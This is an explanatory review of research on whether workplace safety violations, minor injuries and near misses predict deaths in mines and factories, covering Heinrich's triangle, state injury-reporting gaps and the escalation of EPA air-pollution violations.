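Accident rates were about 2 percent lower in the year after an inspection, whether or not the inspector found anything wrong. The reduction appeared after planned inspections and referrals but not after complaint inspections. The researchers suggest that an inspection draws managers' attention to safety even if it ends without a fine. The result conflicts with the older finding that only inspections with penalties reduce injuries. The reduction is also far smaller than the earlier estimate of 22 percent, although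 the older study covered only large plants, over a longer period and several decades earlier.

If inspections now have such a small effect, enforcement is unlikely to be masking a large difference between plants with an isolated violation and plants with none. More likely, one bad inspection is weak evidence about a plant. Most plants have something an inspector could cite, and whether she finds it on a particular day is partly luck. Bad findings in several years are harder to attribute to luck.

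Some of the association may reflect what OSHA already knew from complaints or accidents. Inspectors must visit a plant more than once to find violations in several years, and OSHA tends to return to plants it already considers dangerous. The injury figures also come from employers, many of whom apparently never file them. If careless employers are the least likely to file, the worst plants are missing from the data and the true link could be stronger than the analysis found.

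### What researchers found in mines

Mines should give a clearer answer, since MSHA inspects all of them every year and operators must report injuries. *Designing a Pilot Program for Strategic Mine Safety and Health Improvements* (Morantz, Glickman and colleagues, 2012) used MSHA's records from 1983 to 2010 to forecast which mines would be most dangerous, to help the agency decide where to send inspectors.

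Morantz and colleagues built six models, three for coal mines and three for all other mines. In each group, one model predicted total injuries, one traumatic injuries and one deaths. Traumatic injuries are a narrower class that operators are less likely to leave out of their reports. The researchers considered them the best target for forecasting, because the count of total injuries depends heavily on how honestly a mine reports and deaths are too rare.

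The initial list had about 300 possible predictors, including each mine's past injuries, violations, inspections, output and age. For coal mines, it also included data on geology and unions. A regression tree reduced the list to between 20 and 30. This method finds the predictor and cut-off that best split the mines into a more dangerous and a less dangerous group, splits each group again in the same way, and stops when further splits add little.

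The surviving predictors went into a model of this form:

log(expected injuries) = baseline + log(hours worked) + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is a predictor, such as last year's rate of violations, and each *b* is its weight. The term for hours worked means that the model in effect predicts injuries per hour, so a mine isn't rated as dangerous just because it employs many people. The actual number of injuries varies around the expected number according to a Poisson distribution, the standard way to describe counts of fairly rare events. The weights could change gradually from quarter to quarter, so the model could adapt to new laws or machinery.

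Past injuries dominated the final lists. The table shows how many of the six models used some of the main predictors.

| Predictor | Models using it |
|---|---|
| Mine's total injury rate over the previous four quarters | 4 |
| Location in central Appalachia | 3 |
| Coal production mostly underground | 3 |
| Mine's traumatic injury rate over the previous four quarters | 2 |
| Injury rate at all mines under the same controlling company | 2 |
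| Hours of inspection relative to hours worked | 2 |
| Age of the mine | 2 |
| Significant and substantial violations per hour of inspection | 1 |
| Share of violations involving high or reckless negligence | 1 |
| Rate of violations judged unlikely to injure anyone | 1 |
| Penalty points at all mines under the same controlling company | 1 |

No measure of violations entered more than one model. Violations may still be related to injuries, because a regression tree that has already split the mines by past injuries will use a violation measure only if it adds new information, and mines with many violations may well have had many injuries too. But citations seem to add only a little for someone who already has good data on past injuries.

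The tree's predictors did sometimes include violations that inspectors had judged unlikely to injure anyone, which is about as close as the study comes to testing minor violations. But their inclusion doesn't show how strongly they predicted injuries, or even whether more of these violations went with more injuries or fewer. They could go with fewer, because an inspector who has time to write up small problems may be in a mine without large ones.

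### How well the mine forecasts worked

Morantz and colleagues held out the last quarter of 2010 to test the forecasts. Their benchmark was each mine's average injuries over the previous four quarters. They ranked the mines separately by expected number of injuries and by expected injury rate, then counted how many of the top-ranked mines went on to have injuries.

The ranking by number did better than the ranking by rate. It beat its benchmark at picking out mines that would have at least one injury whenever it flagged between 75 and 1,200 coal mines, or between 104 and 7,000 other mines. The ranking by rate beat its benchmark mainly when it flagged a modest number of mines, and often did worse when it flagged more. A ranking by number tends to pick large mines, where more people can get hurt, so it is less useful for finding mines that are unusually dangerous to work in.

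These results don't isolate what violations contribute. The benchmark uses only past injuries, while the full models add violations, location, size, age and many other things, any of which could account for the improvement. Comparing the models' forecasts with and without the violation measures would have been more informative.

The forecasts of deaths were much weaker. The ranking by death rate did worse than its benchmark almost throughout, and worse than picking mines at random. Morantz and colleagues call this puzzling and think it is probably a statistical anomaly, since deaths are rare and they tested the model on only one quarter. In that quarter, workers died at 18 of 1,560 coal mines and 16 of 9,465 other mines. Even a perfect model that flagged 200 coal mines would have been right about only 18 of them. With so few cases, one or two accidents could make a model look much better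 or worse, so the failure is weak evidence about whether citations predict deaths.

### Violations and injuries in the same mine

Morantz and colleagues also compared violations with injuries directly. They scored each mine in each quarter as follows:

log(1 + significant and substantial violations) ÷ log(1 + hours of inspection)

A mine with 3 such violations in 99 hours of inspection scores 0.30, and one with 15 violations in the same time scores 0.60. Dividing by inspection time matters because an inspector who stays longer finds more violations. The results hardly changed when the researchers tried other measures.

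Among small coal mines, those with higher scores clearly had more traumatic injuries, and the relationship was nearly linear. Among large mines and mines for other materials, the relationship was weak and appeared only in parts of the data. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. It compares violations and injuries in the same quarter, so it doesn't show that violations come first, and some citations may have followed an accident. The researchers suggest repeating the analysis with violations from earlier periods, which would test whether they predict injuries.

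Violations and injuries also changed differently as mines aged. Coal mines generally had fewer significant and substantial violations as they got older, but medium-sized underground coal mines never had a sustained fall in traumatic injuries. In mines for other materials, violation rates rose and fell repeatedly while injuries eventually declined. These patterns suggest that a falling number of citations is an unreliable sign that a mine is getting safer. They don't prove that compliance is useless, because geology and workforce experience also change over a mine's life.

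Oddly, in data from June 2006 to the end of 2010, the chance of a reported injury rose for several weeks or months after a regular inspection, fell for a sustained period, then rose again. Perhaps miners report more minor injuries just after an inspection, or perhaps people take less care once the inspector leaves. A study that looked only at the first month after a citation could find that citations predict injuries for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous the mine was.

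Unions make mines harder to compare. Morantz and colleagues report that unionised underground coal mines had 13 to 31 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 27 to 83 percent fewer deaths than non-union ones in 1993–2010. The union mines reported more injuries in total, probably because union miners are more likely to report them. MSHA also inspected union mines longer, more often and more intensively, and they paid higher average fines for non-trivial violations. A mine's heavy enforcement record may therefore come partly from having a union that pushes for inspections and may also help prevent deaths.

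### Industry and size

If an analysis ignores industry and workplace size, citations can easily appear to predict deaths when industry or size actually explains the difference. RAND calculated death rates for workplaces of different sizes in 1992–2001, using the deaths OSHA investigated. The table gives annual deaths per 100,000 workers in a few industries.

| Industry | 1–19 employees | 1,000 or more employees |
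|---|---|---|
| Shipyards | 119.1 | 8.0 |
| Electric services | 35.8 | 1.3 |
| Landscaping | 17.3 | 4.1 |
| Fabricated metal | 13.7 | 7.8 |
| Trucking | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Hotels and motels | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Some of these rates rest on only a few deaths, but the general pattern is strong. Across manufacturing, the smallest workplaces had about ten times the death rate of the largest. In a separate analysis of industries with high injury rates, workplaces in metropolitan areas had about 40 percent fewer deaths than those elsewhere. RAND suggests that injured workers in rural areas may take longer to reach a good hospital. That delay would not depend on how carefully an employer follows the rules.

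Death rates were highest in workplaces with fewer than 10 people, and OSHA exempted workplaces with fewer than 11 from its programmed inspections. A five-person machine shop with no citations has therefore probably never had an inspector visit. Its injury log may also be incomplete. In California, workplaces with fewer than 20 employees accounted for 52 percent of reported work deaths in 1992–2001 but only 38 percent of reported hospitalisations, which RAND reads as a sign that small employers leave out more of the less severe injuries.

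Violations probably explain some of the extra danger in small workplaces. In states where federal OSHA inspects workplaces, inspectors cited serious violations in 72 percent of the deaths they investigated at manufacturing plants with fewer than 20 employees, and in 54 percent at plants with 1,000 or more. States that run their own programs showed no such pattern. But even if the shares were equal, small plants would have many more deaths involving violations per worker, because their overall death rate is much higher.

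In mining, the link between violations and injuries is clearest at small coal mines. The researchers don't explain why, but one reason may be that a single foreman in a small mine can be responsible for both the violation an inspector cites and the conditions in which every miner works. A large mine has many crews and supervisors, so a citation in one section is weaker evidence about conditions in another. RAND found a related pattern outside mining. Small workplaces that belonged to small firms generally had lower death rates than equally small ones owned by mid-sized firms. This may be because the owner of a small firm is more likely to be on site, though RAND acknowledges that this explanation is speculative.

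Construction firms don't fit this account neatly, since a builder's record combines many sites and crews. But falls, which kill many construction workers, often involve something an inspector can see, such as an unprotected roof edge. Serious violations may predict deaths in construction because inspectors there cite the hazards that kill people. In a factory, a long list of citations may be mostly about dust, paperwork and guards on machines that injure hands, so it could reveal a lot about the plant without helping much to predict deaths there.

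## Do minor injuries and near misses predict deaths?

The idea that small accidents predict large ones is older than OSHA and MSHA. Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company studied about 50,000 incidents and concluded in a 1931 book that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many still use it to justify recording and investigating minor accidents.

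The triangle combines two claims, that the ratio of small to large accidents is stable and that both have the same causes. A stable ratio wouldn't by itself show which sites are dangerous. Suppose 100 factories have 3,000 near misses, 290 minor injuries and 10 major injuries between them. That fits Heinrich's ratio exactly, but all ten major injuries could have happened at the factories with the fewest near misses. Counting a factory's small accidents helps predict a large one there only if something at the factory causes both, such as a loose roof or a manager who neglects hazards of every kind.

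Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because his data are no longer available, as Yorio and Moore (2018) point out in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*. Later researchers have disagreed about whether any fixed ratio exists, and a British study of medication errors found none. Researchers also disagree about whether minor and fatal accidents have the same causes. Yorio and Moore cite one study that found different causes and another, of British railways, that found the same ones. Fred Manuele, a prominent critic of Heinrich, argued in 2011 that many deaths and severe injuries happen without any warning from earlier minor incidents.

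### Following mines from one year to the next

Yorio and Moore used MSHA's records to test whether a mine's lesser accidents predict a death there the following year. They studied 27,446 mines that were active for at least two consecutive years between 2000 and 2012. Nearly half were sand and gravel operations, about a quarter were stone mines and a fifth were coal mines. They counted 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year.

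They sorted all other incidents into four groups: permanently disabling injuries, injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays, lesser injuries that still needed more than first aid, and near misses. Their basic model was a logistic regression, which in its adjusted form looks like this:

log(odds of a fatal accident this year) = a + b₁ × (incidents last year) + b₂ × log(hours worked this year)

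The *odds ratio* for an incident is e raised to the power b₁. An odds ratio of 1.10 means that each additional incident last year multiplies the odds of a fatal accident this year by 1.10. Because fatal accidents are rare, their probability also rises by about 10 percent.

Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis in *Lagging or leading?* with 24,910 mines and 413 fatal accidents from 2006 to 2017. The two studies share seven years of data, so they are only partly independent. The table gives the odds ratios from both, with asterisks marking results that were not statistically significant.

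| Each additional incident last year | 2000–2012, unadjusted | 2000–2012, adjusted for hours and other incidents | 2006–2017, adjusted for hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | 1.13* |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01* | 1.02 |
| Lesser reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01* | 1.04 |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Mine size explains most of the unadjusted effects. Mines that had a death averaged 5.5 injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays the year before, compared with 0.5 at other mines. Their injury rate per hour worked was only about twice as high.

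The adjusted effects, which show whether a mine is dangerous for its size, are small. The averages in the later study imply that it covered about 180,000 mine-years (one mine observed for one year), so roughly one mine-year in 430 had a fatal accident. Ten more near misses would multiply those odds by about 1.34, to about one in 320.

The two studies' apparent disagreement about which injuries matter after adjustment may come mostly from their models. Yorio and Moore put all four kinds of incident into one model, while the later study tested each kind separately. Mines with many lost-day injuries also tend to have many lesser injuries (the correlation was 0.66), so neither count adds much to a model that includes the other. The later study's estimate for disabling injuries is also too imprecise to contradict the earlier one, since the plausible range runs from 0.83 to 1.54.

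### The definition of a severe injury

Heinrich's triangle implies that a more severe injury should be a stronger warning of a death. In the unadjusted results, a disabling injury was the strongest warning and a near miss the weakest, as expected. But contrary to the triangle, an injury without lost workdays raised the odds of a death more than an injury with them.

Yorio and Moore then measured severity by the total workdays lost or restricted because of injuries at each mine. With this measure, the groups fell in the order Heinrich would have predicted. The odds ratios below compare each group with mines that had no such days in the previous year.

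| Lost or restricted days last year | Unadjusted | Adjusted for hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 2.55 | 0.95* |
| 17–100 | 6.30 | 1.75 |
| More than 100 | 17.34 | 2.69 |

The pattern was similar for the average number of lost days per incident. After adjusting for hours, only mines with an average above 10 days had clearly higher odds of a death (odds ratio 1.64). Mines with small totals or low averages were no more likely to have a death than mines with no lost days.

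These results probably look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after trying several and seeing where the effects changed. They didn't test the final groups on new data.

The ratio is even less settled. Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 near misses would raise the risk of a death as much as one disabling injury. They seem to have added up the 8 percent increase from each near miss, but in a logistic model the effects multiply, so about 25 near misses would be enough (1.08²⁵ ≈ 6.8), or about 16 with the adjusted figures. In any case, they conclude that their data don't support a fixed ratio.

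*Enhancing severe injury surveillance* (Poplin, Miller and colleagues, 2013) gives stronger evidence that severity matters. It covers US bituminous coal mines from 1996 to 2006 and uses a medical scale that rates injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable). The researchers adjusted for the number of employees and whether the mine was underground. They added one to each mine's injury count for the previous year and estimated how the odds of a death changed each time that total doubled, so going from no injuries to one counts as a doubling.

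| Injuries counted | Odds ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| All (1–6) | 1.08 | 0.95–1.23 |
| Moderate or worse (2–6) | 1.15 | 0.95–1.41 |
| Serious or worse (3–6) | 2.02 | 1.17–3.46 |

Only the serious injuries clearly predicted a death. Of the nearly 46,000 injuries that the researchers could score, just 206 were serious or worse. Nearly all the sprains, cuts and bruises that fill a mine's injury log fell in the lower categories.

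In Poplin and colleagues' raw counts, a death occurred in 13 of the 153 mine-years that followed a year with a serious injury (8.5 percent), compared with 182 of the 15,855 other mine-years (1.1 percent). A death was therefore about seven times as likely after a year with a serious injury, before any adjustment for mine size. But as a warning, a serious injury would have been a false alarm about eleven times in twelve, and 93 percent of the mine-years with a death had no serious injury the year before. Incomplete records account for some of these misses, because the researchers couldn't score nearly a fifth of all injuries, including those that MSHA recorded only as "multiple injuries".

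### What counts as a near miss in a mine

The near misses in these studies are accidents on a list that MSHA requires mines to report even if nobody is hurt, including unplanned roof falls, explosions, fires that burn for more than 30 minutes and failures of hoisting equipment. Minor ones, such as a miner tripping over a cable and keeping his balance, don't appear in the data. This is why the mines in the 2000–2012 study reported about seven injuries for every near miss, whereas Heinrich's ratio was ten near misses for every minor injury.

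*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) presents the 2000–2012 analysis again for the mining industry, so it doesn't count as another test. But it adds a breakdown of causes, which helps show whether small and large accidents have the same causes. A dash in the table means the cause was not among the ten most common.

| Cause | Deaths | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Lesser reportable injuries | Near misses |
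|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage | 28.9% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 18.8% | 11.3% | 15.5% | – |
| Slips and falls | 9.8% | 24.7% | 11.6% | – |
| Roof falls | 8.8% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 73.2% |
| Handling material | – | 33.7% | 34.6% | – |
| Hand tools | – | 8.8% | 21.2% | – |

Handling material caused about a third of the non-disabling injuries but at most 1.3 percent of the deaths. Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, caused the most deaths but a fairly small share of the minor injuries. A mine could prevent half its minor injuries by teaching people to lift properly and buying better hand tools, without much changing its miners' risk of death.

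The breakdown also suggests another explanation for the link between near misses and deaths. Nearly three quarters of the near misses were roof falls, which happen in underground mines, and underground mines are more dangerous. In the coal data that Poplin and colleagues used, the odds of a death were three times as high underground. Neither Yorio and Moore nor the 2020 follow-up adjusted for whether a mine was underground, so roof falls may predict deaths partly because they happen in the more dangerous type of mine.

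Moore and colleagues argue that lesser accidents can predict deaths even though their physical causes differ greatly, because both may reflect how seriously managers take safety. That is plausible, but the models contain no measure of management, so they can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that some types of mine have both more lesser accidents and more deaths.

Poplin and colleagues looked for common causes more directly by reading the accident reports for the 13 pairs in which a death followed a serious injury at the same mine. In six pairs, the injury and the death happened in similar circumstances. In one, the rigging or temporary supports failed both times while experienced mechanics were repairing equipment. In others, rock fell from the roof in both years. With so few cases, this shows only that a serious injury is sometimes followed by a death from a similar accident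 at the same mine.

### More near misses after a death

Yorio and colleagues also tested whether a death predicts what a mine reports the following year. Mines where someone had died reported 67 percent more near misses than other mines, after adjusting for hours worked. Their injury counts were 8 to 21 percent higher, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

The researchers think a death makes miners and managers more alert to near misses and more willing to report them. If the mines had become more dangerous, injuries should have risen too. If the researchers are right, a rise in near-miss reports could mean that a mine is becoming more dangerous or that people there are reporting a larger share of near misses, and the count alone would not show which.

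However, the model compares mines that had a death with mines that didn't, so it doesn't show that reports rose at any particular mine. Underground mines have more deaths and more roof falls every year, which would produce the same result even if no mine changed its reporting. Comparing each mine's reports before and after a death would largely settle whether reports rose.

### Fewer injuries but as many deaths

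Krause (2011), a safety consultant, argued in *Accidents just happen?* that national statistics refute Heinrich, because minor injuries had fallen for years while deaths had stayed level or risen. He acknowledged that a severe recession had distorted some of the figures.

The gap also appears in more recent data. Private employers reported 14 percent fewer injuries in 2024 than in 2016, down from 2.72 million to 2.34 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). These figures exclude illnesses, which Covid pushed up sharply. Deaths fell by only 2 percent over the same years, from 5,190 to 5,070, and the death rate fell from 3.6 to 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers, according to the bureau's *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026).

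This is good evidence against the idea that reducing minor injuries reduces deaths in proportion, but weak evidence about whether minor injuries help to identify dangerous sites. Many work deaths have little to do with the hazards that cause most recorded injuries. The bureau's *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) attributes 1,937 deaths to transport incidents, 733 to violence, including suicide, and 410 to drug or alcohol overdoses, which together make up about 60 percent of the total. The death count also includes government workers and the self-employed, whom the injury figures leave out. And if employers have become less likely to record injuries, some of the apparent improvement did not happen.

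### States with safe-looking building sites

A comparison of US states is harder to reconcile with Heinrich. In *States with low non-fatal injury rates have high fatality rates and vice-versa* (2013), Mendeloff and Burns compared states' reported injury rates in construction with their death rates. The correlations were between −0.30 and −0.70, so states that reported fewer injuries tended to have more deaths per worker.

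Mendeloff and Gray (2020) found the same pattern over a longer period in *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, which covers 24 states from 1996 to 2014. They counted injuries that led to days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job, and left out deaths from violence, highway crashes and public transport. The correlation between injury rates and death rates was −0.37. Construction employers in Georgia reported half the injury rate of those in Wisconsin, but Georgia's death rate was 2.5 times as high. Texas had half of California's reported injury rate, but its death rate was over 30 percent higher.

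Mendeloff and Gray think that employers in some states are more likely to suppress injury reports, and that these employers often care less about safety. If that is right, the death rate is a better measure of danger than the reported injury rate. Compensation rules also affect what workers report. Reported injury rates are 30 to 40 percent lower in states where an injured worker must wait seven days for benefits than in states where the wait is three days. A worker with a sprained wrist has less reason to report it if he will probably be back at work before benefits start.

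Different causes alone can't explain the clearly negative correlation between deaths and minor injuries, because if the two were unrelated, the correlation should be near zero. The mix of construction work doesn't explain it either, since the correlation was even more negative among specialty trade contractors, the largest part of the industry.

Other differences between the states could still contribute. According to RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012), the states with few reported injuries and many deaths tended to be in the South, with lower wages and weaker unions. Some of these differences could affect deaths even if employers in every state reported injuries equally honestly. The state figures also can't show that the employers who hide injuries are the ones whose workers die, although Mendeloff and Gray suspect this.

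Mendeloff and Burns found a much weaker negative correlation when they compared fatal and non-fatal falls from heights. Such falls may be harder to conceal than a strained back, and the same missing guardrail can cause a broken leg or a death. Comparing injuries from the same hazard therefore seems to remove much of the distortion, though it didn't reveal a clear positive link.

Misreading such figures has affected policy. When Congress considered requiring firms to set up safety programs in 1999, opponents pointed out that California, Washington and Oregon already required them and had above-average rates of lost-workday injuries. But all three had death rates well below the national average.

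### Why the mine and state results can both be right

The number of injuries a workplace reports depends on how many happen and on what share of them gets reported:

reported injuries = actual injuries × share reported

Suppose one state has 6 injuries per 100 workers and its employers report 30 percent of them, while another has 4 and its employers report 80 percent. The reported rates are 1.8 and 3.2, so the more dangerous state looks safer. If employers in both states reported the same share, the ranking would be correct.

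Mines are closer to that second case. They all report to one federal agency under the same rules, and its inspectors visit every year. Moore and colleagues think mines are unlikely to leave out many moderate or severe injuries, though they expect some under-reporting of lesser ones. Differences between mines' reports should therefore reflect actual danger more than differences between states' reports do. The mine studies and the state studies don't really conflict, because mines don't differ from each other in the same ways that states do.

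Differences in reporting could also explain why past injury rates didn't predict later fatal accidents at construction firms. Some firms may have had high rates because they were dangerous, and others because they reported more of their injuries. But nobody has compared the share of injuries that individual firms report with their deaths, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

Even mines differ in how openly they report. Unionised coal mines reported more injuries but had fewer deaths. Yorio and colleagues cite research on commercial aviation linking more incident reports to fewer deaths. Mendeloff, quoted by RAND, compares injury reports to hospitals' reports of medical errors, where a high number often means staff are honest and have more chances to learn.

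A high count of minor injuries is therefore ambiguous unless we know how complete the reporting is. One check is to compare minor injuries with outcomes that are hard to hide. A builder that reports two amputations but no cuts or sprains in five years probably had minor injuries that it didn't report. Used this way, Heinrich's triangle is a rough test of an employer's honesty, and too few minor injuries relative to serious ones is a warning sign.

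### Looking for precursors

Krause proposes that companies stop counting all minor injuries equally and look for *precursors*, meaning high-risk situations in which the safeguards are missing, ineffective or ignored. When a worker falls from a scaffold and is only bruised, the company learns much more about its risk of a death than when a worker strains their back lifting a box, because the same fall could have killed the worker.

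He argues that a disaster is unlikely to happen the first time something goes wrong. For a leaking pipe to start a fire, the pipe must contain something flammable, workers and inspectors must all miss the leak, and something nearby must ignite it. All of this could happen the first time a pipe leaks, but it is much more likely at a plant where pipes leak often and nobody reports the leaks. People at such a plant would have had many chances to notice the problem before the fire.

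Krause gives no figures showing that sites with more precursors later have more deaths, and he advises companies on preventing serious accidents for a living. The best support for his view comes from research on which accidents share causes. Yorio and colleagues describe Linda Bellamy's 2015 study of 23,000 serious reportable accidents, which concluded that frequent, less severe accidents can reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same type of hazard. For example, a company can learn about fatal falls from less severe falls off ladders, but it can't learn about electrocution from them.

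The natural test would be whether a mine's haulage accidents predict haulage deaths and its roof falls predict deaths from roof falls. Moore and colleagues decided against splitting their data by cause because each group would have had too few deaths, even with 13 years of records from every kind of mine in the country.

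## Do minor environmental violations lead to major ones?

Pollution records are better suited than workplace records to showing whether minor violations come before serious ones. EPA's database lists each plant's compliance status every quarter, so researchers can see what status a plant had just before it received a more serious one. Workplace records are a poor guide because OSHA may not return to a plant for years.

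Air pollution records show a lot of *persistence*, meaning that the same plant stays in violation or keeps returning to it. They also show some *escalation*, meaning that a plant goes from minor violations to more serious ones, but part of this comes from the way regulators label violations. The two patterns are easy to confuse. A refinery that files its emissions report late every year shows persistence. If it files late one year and releases benzene the next, that counts as escalation, even if the late report had nothing to do with the release.

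### How a plant's status changes

Under the Clean Air Act, a plant in compliance can expect regular inspections. If an inspector finds a violation, or the plant reports one itself, the plant becomes an ordinary violator. It then gets more inspections, which can reveal more violations, and it returns to compliance only once it has resolved them all.

The most serious status is high priority violator. From 2007 to 2013, the years the main study covers, EPA reserved it for plants that met at least one of 15 criteria. A plant can move into it from ordinary violator status or directly from compliance. Plants with this status face fixed deadlines for resolving violations, closer scrutiny and higher fines. A plant keeps the status until it resolves every outstanding violation, including any that wouldn't have triggered the status on their own.

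Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, describe a large Texas oil refinery that had only low-level violations until 2011, when a valve that should have been open was closed during work to make the plant more efficient. Pressure built up in a pipeline, which leaked benzene and other chemicals. Regulators classified the refinery as a high priority violator because the leak came from an unauthorised source. In 2012 it had another low-level release, much like the earlier ones, but was fined twice as much. The refinery returned to normal scrutiny in 2013, after two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

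Nothing in the account suggests that the earlier releases had anything to do with the closed valve, even though the refinery's record shows an escalation from low-level violations to a high priority one.

Water and hazardous-waste law have a similar label, *significant noncompliance*, for violations that regulators consider especially serious.

### Grave labels for missing paperwork

A plant could become a high priority violator without releasing anything above its limits, because one of the 15 criteria was a substantial violation of the rules on testing, monitoring, recordkeeping or reporting. Such violations aren't always trivial. A plant that doesn't measure its emissions may be polluting heavily without anyone knowing, but the label alone doesn't show whether it is.

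Another criterion covered violations by a "chronic or recalcitrant violator", so a plant could become a high priority violator through a long series of similar violations, none worse than the last. Anyone who tests whether ordinary violations predict high priority ones will therefore find some connection simply because EPA wrote one into the definition.

EPA uses the "high priority" label mainly to decide which violations it and the states should scrutinize most. EPA said in its earlier policy that it chose the term to convey this purpose. The revised policy, *Timely and Appropriate Enforcement Response to High Priority Violations* (2014), describes these violations as needing extra scrutiny to make sure that state and local agencies respond properly. It also narrowed the criteria, so counts of high priority violators from before 2014 aren't comparable with today's.

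Plants with the label pollute more on average. Blundell and colleagues estimated the harm from each plant's emissions of common pollutants such as soot, sulphur dioxide and lead. The table shows the average harm per plant per quarter, in millions of dollars.

| Industry | In compliance | Ordinary violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 14.9 | 60.7 | 97.5 |
| Wood and petroleum products | 0.9 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
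| Mining and extraction | 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Metal manufacturing | 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

These figures include both legal and illegal emissions. A large power station pollutes more than a small one even if it follows every rule, and it also has more permit conditions to break and more inspections. The differences between the columns may therefore reflect the size of the plants as much as how well they comply with the rules.

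### How often ordinary violators become high priority violators

The study covers 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting industries from the start of 2007 to September 2013. Of these plants, 88.4 percent stayed in compliance throughout, 7.4 percent were ordinary violators at some point but never high priority violators, and 4.2 percent were high priority violators for at least one quarter.

An earlier draft of the paper has the most complete figures on plants' status from one quarter to the next. The columns below show a plant's status in the previous quarter.

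| What happened in a quarter | In compliance | Ordinary violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| New violation | 0.32% | 3.24% | 9.34% |
| Fine | 0.15% | 2.75% | 11.92% |
| Average fine, including zeros | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Became a high priority violator | 0.14% | 1.64% | – |

An ordinary violator was about 12 times as likely as a plant in compliance to become a high priority violator in the next quarter, but the risk was still low. If the quarterly rates held for a year, about 6 in 100 ordinary violators would become high priority violators, compared with about 1 in 180 plants in compliance.

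Part of the gap arises because agencies inspected ordinary violators nearly three times as often, which gave them more chances to find serious violations. Dividing each rate by the share of plants inspected reduces the ratio from 12 to about 4. This correction is rough, because regulators learn about some violations from the plants themselves and may search known violators more thoroughly. It also doesn't adjust for plant size, or for the plants that got the label for being chronic violators.

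The rates in the table imply that about three in four moves into high priority violator status came directly from compliance (roughly 3,150, compared with 1,100 from ordinary violator status). Plants in compliance had a much lower risk, but there were more than 30 of them for every ordinary violator. A regulator who watched only ordinary violators would have missed most of the plants that were about to become high priority violators.

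The true share of high priority violators with no earlier minor violation is probably lower than three in four. A plant that had an ordinary violation in 2008, fixed it and became a high priority violator in 2010 counts as coming from compliance. Blundell and colleagues also treated plants of unknown status as compliant, and left out notices of violation that led to neither a fine nor a change in status, because they thought these were probably minor. Some states also weren't reporting lesser violations to EPA before 2010, which would make some plants seem to jump straight to high priority status. The researchers looked for a rise in reported violations in 2010, found no systematic one, and concluded that the records had since been corrected.

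Still, a plant might plausibly skip the middle stage. A single grave violation, such as building without a permit, is enough for the label. The study also found that compliant plants that made a large investment were more likely to become violators of either kind over the next two quarters. The researchers think these investments were mostly meant to raise output, and they cite evidence that regulators look more closely at a plant after a large investment. An expanding plant may therefore deserve attention even if it has no violations.

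### Plants that stay in violation

It is much easier to see that serious violations persist. The 4.2 percent of plants that were ever high priority violators had that status for an average of about two years out of less than seven. If the same number of quarters in high priority status had been spread randomly across all plants, nearly 30 percent of plants would have had at least one.

Some of this persistence is bureaucratic. EPA counts a violation as resolved only after the agencies have confirmed that the plant complies, collected all the penalties and issued a memo closing the case. A plant could stop its illegal emissions in March and remain a high priority violator until the following winter because it is still disputing the fine.

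Repeated repairs are better evidence that some plants have lasting problems. The data don't directly record spending on pollution control, so investments were inferred mainly from EPA's records of resolved violations. About 30 percent of investments were followed by another at the same plant within six quarters, compared with the 2.3 percent expected if investments had happened at random. In some cases the first repair probably didn't work. In the quarter after investing, 49 percent of high priority violators were back in compliance, 26 percent were ordinary violators and 25 percent were still high priority violators.

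Among both ordinary violators and high priority violators, plants with more past violations were more likely to have further violations, inspections and fines. Blundell and colleagues added up each plant's violations since it last left compliance and reduced the weight of each by 10 percent a quarter, so a year-old violation counted about two-thirds as much as a new one. The result fits the pattern in OSHA's records, where some plants seem to be worse than others for lasting reasons, but it doesn't show that their violations become more serious over time.

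Many plants still have long-standing violations. In January 2026, EPA's database listed 697 facilities with high priority air violations dating back more than 34 months, according to the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter enforcement. Another 3,001 had been in significant noncompliance with the Clean Water Act for at least three years. The group also found that only 12 percent of facilities with air pollution violations had faced enforcement action in the previous year. Some violations may therefore stay open because nobody is pressing the plant to fix them, which is different from a plant getting worse despite pressure.

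### Why plants put off repairs

Blundell and colleagues built a model of how a plant decides whether to fix its violations. Each quarter, the regulator first decides whether to inspect. Both sides then learn whether there is a new violation, whether the plant must pay a fine and what its status is. A plant that is out of compliance then decides whether to invest in pollution control. It invests if

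cost of investing < β × (expected future costs without investing − expected future costs after investing)

Future costs come from fines, inspections, new violations and high priority status itself, which can damage a plant's reputation. A cost counts slightly less for each quarter it is delayed, by a factor β of about 0.987. The cost of investing varies at random from quarter to quarter; for example, a repair may be cheaper during a planned shutdown. The researchers estimated the costs that best explain when plants actually invested, and allowed these costs to differ between plants.

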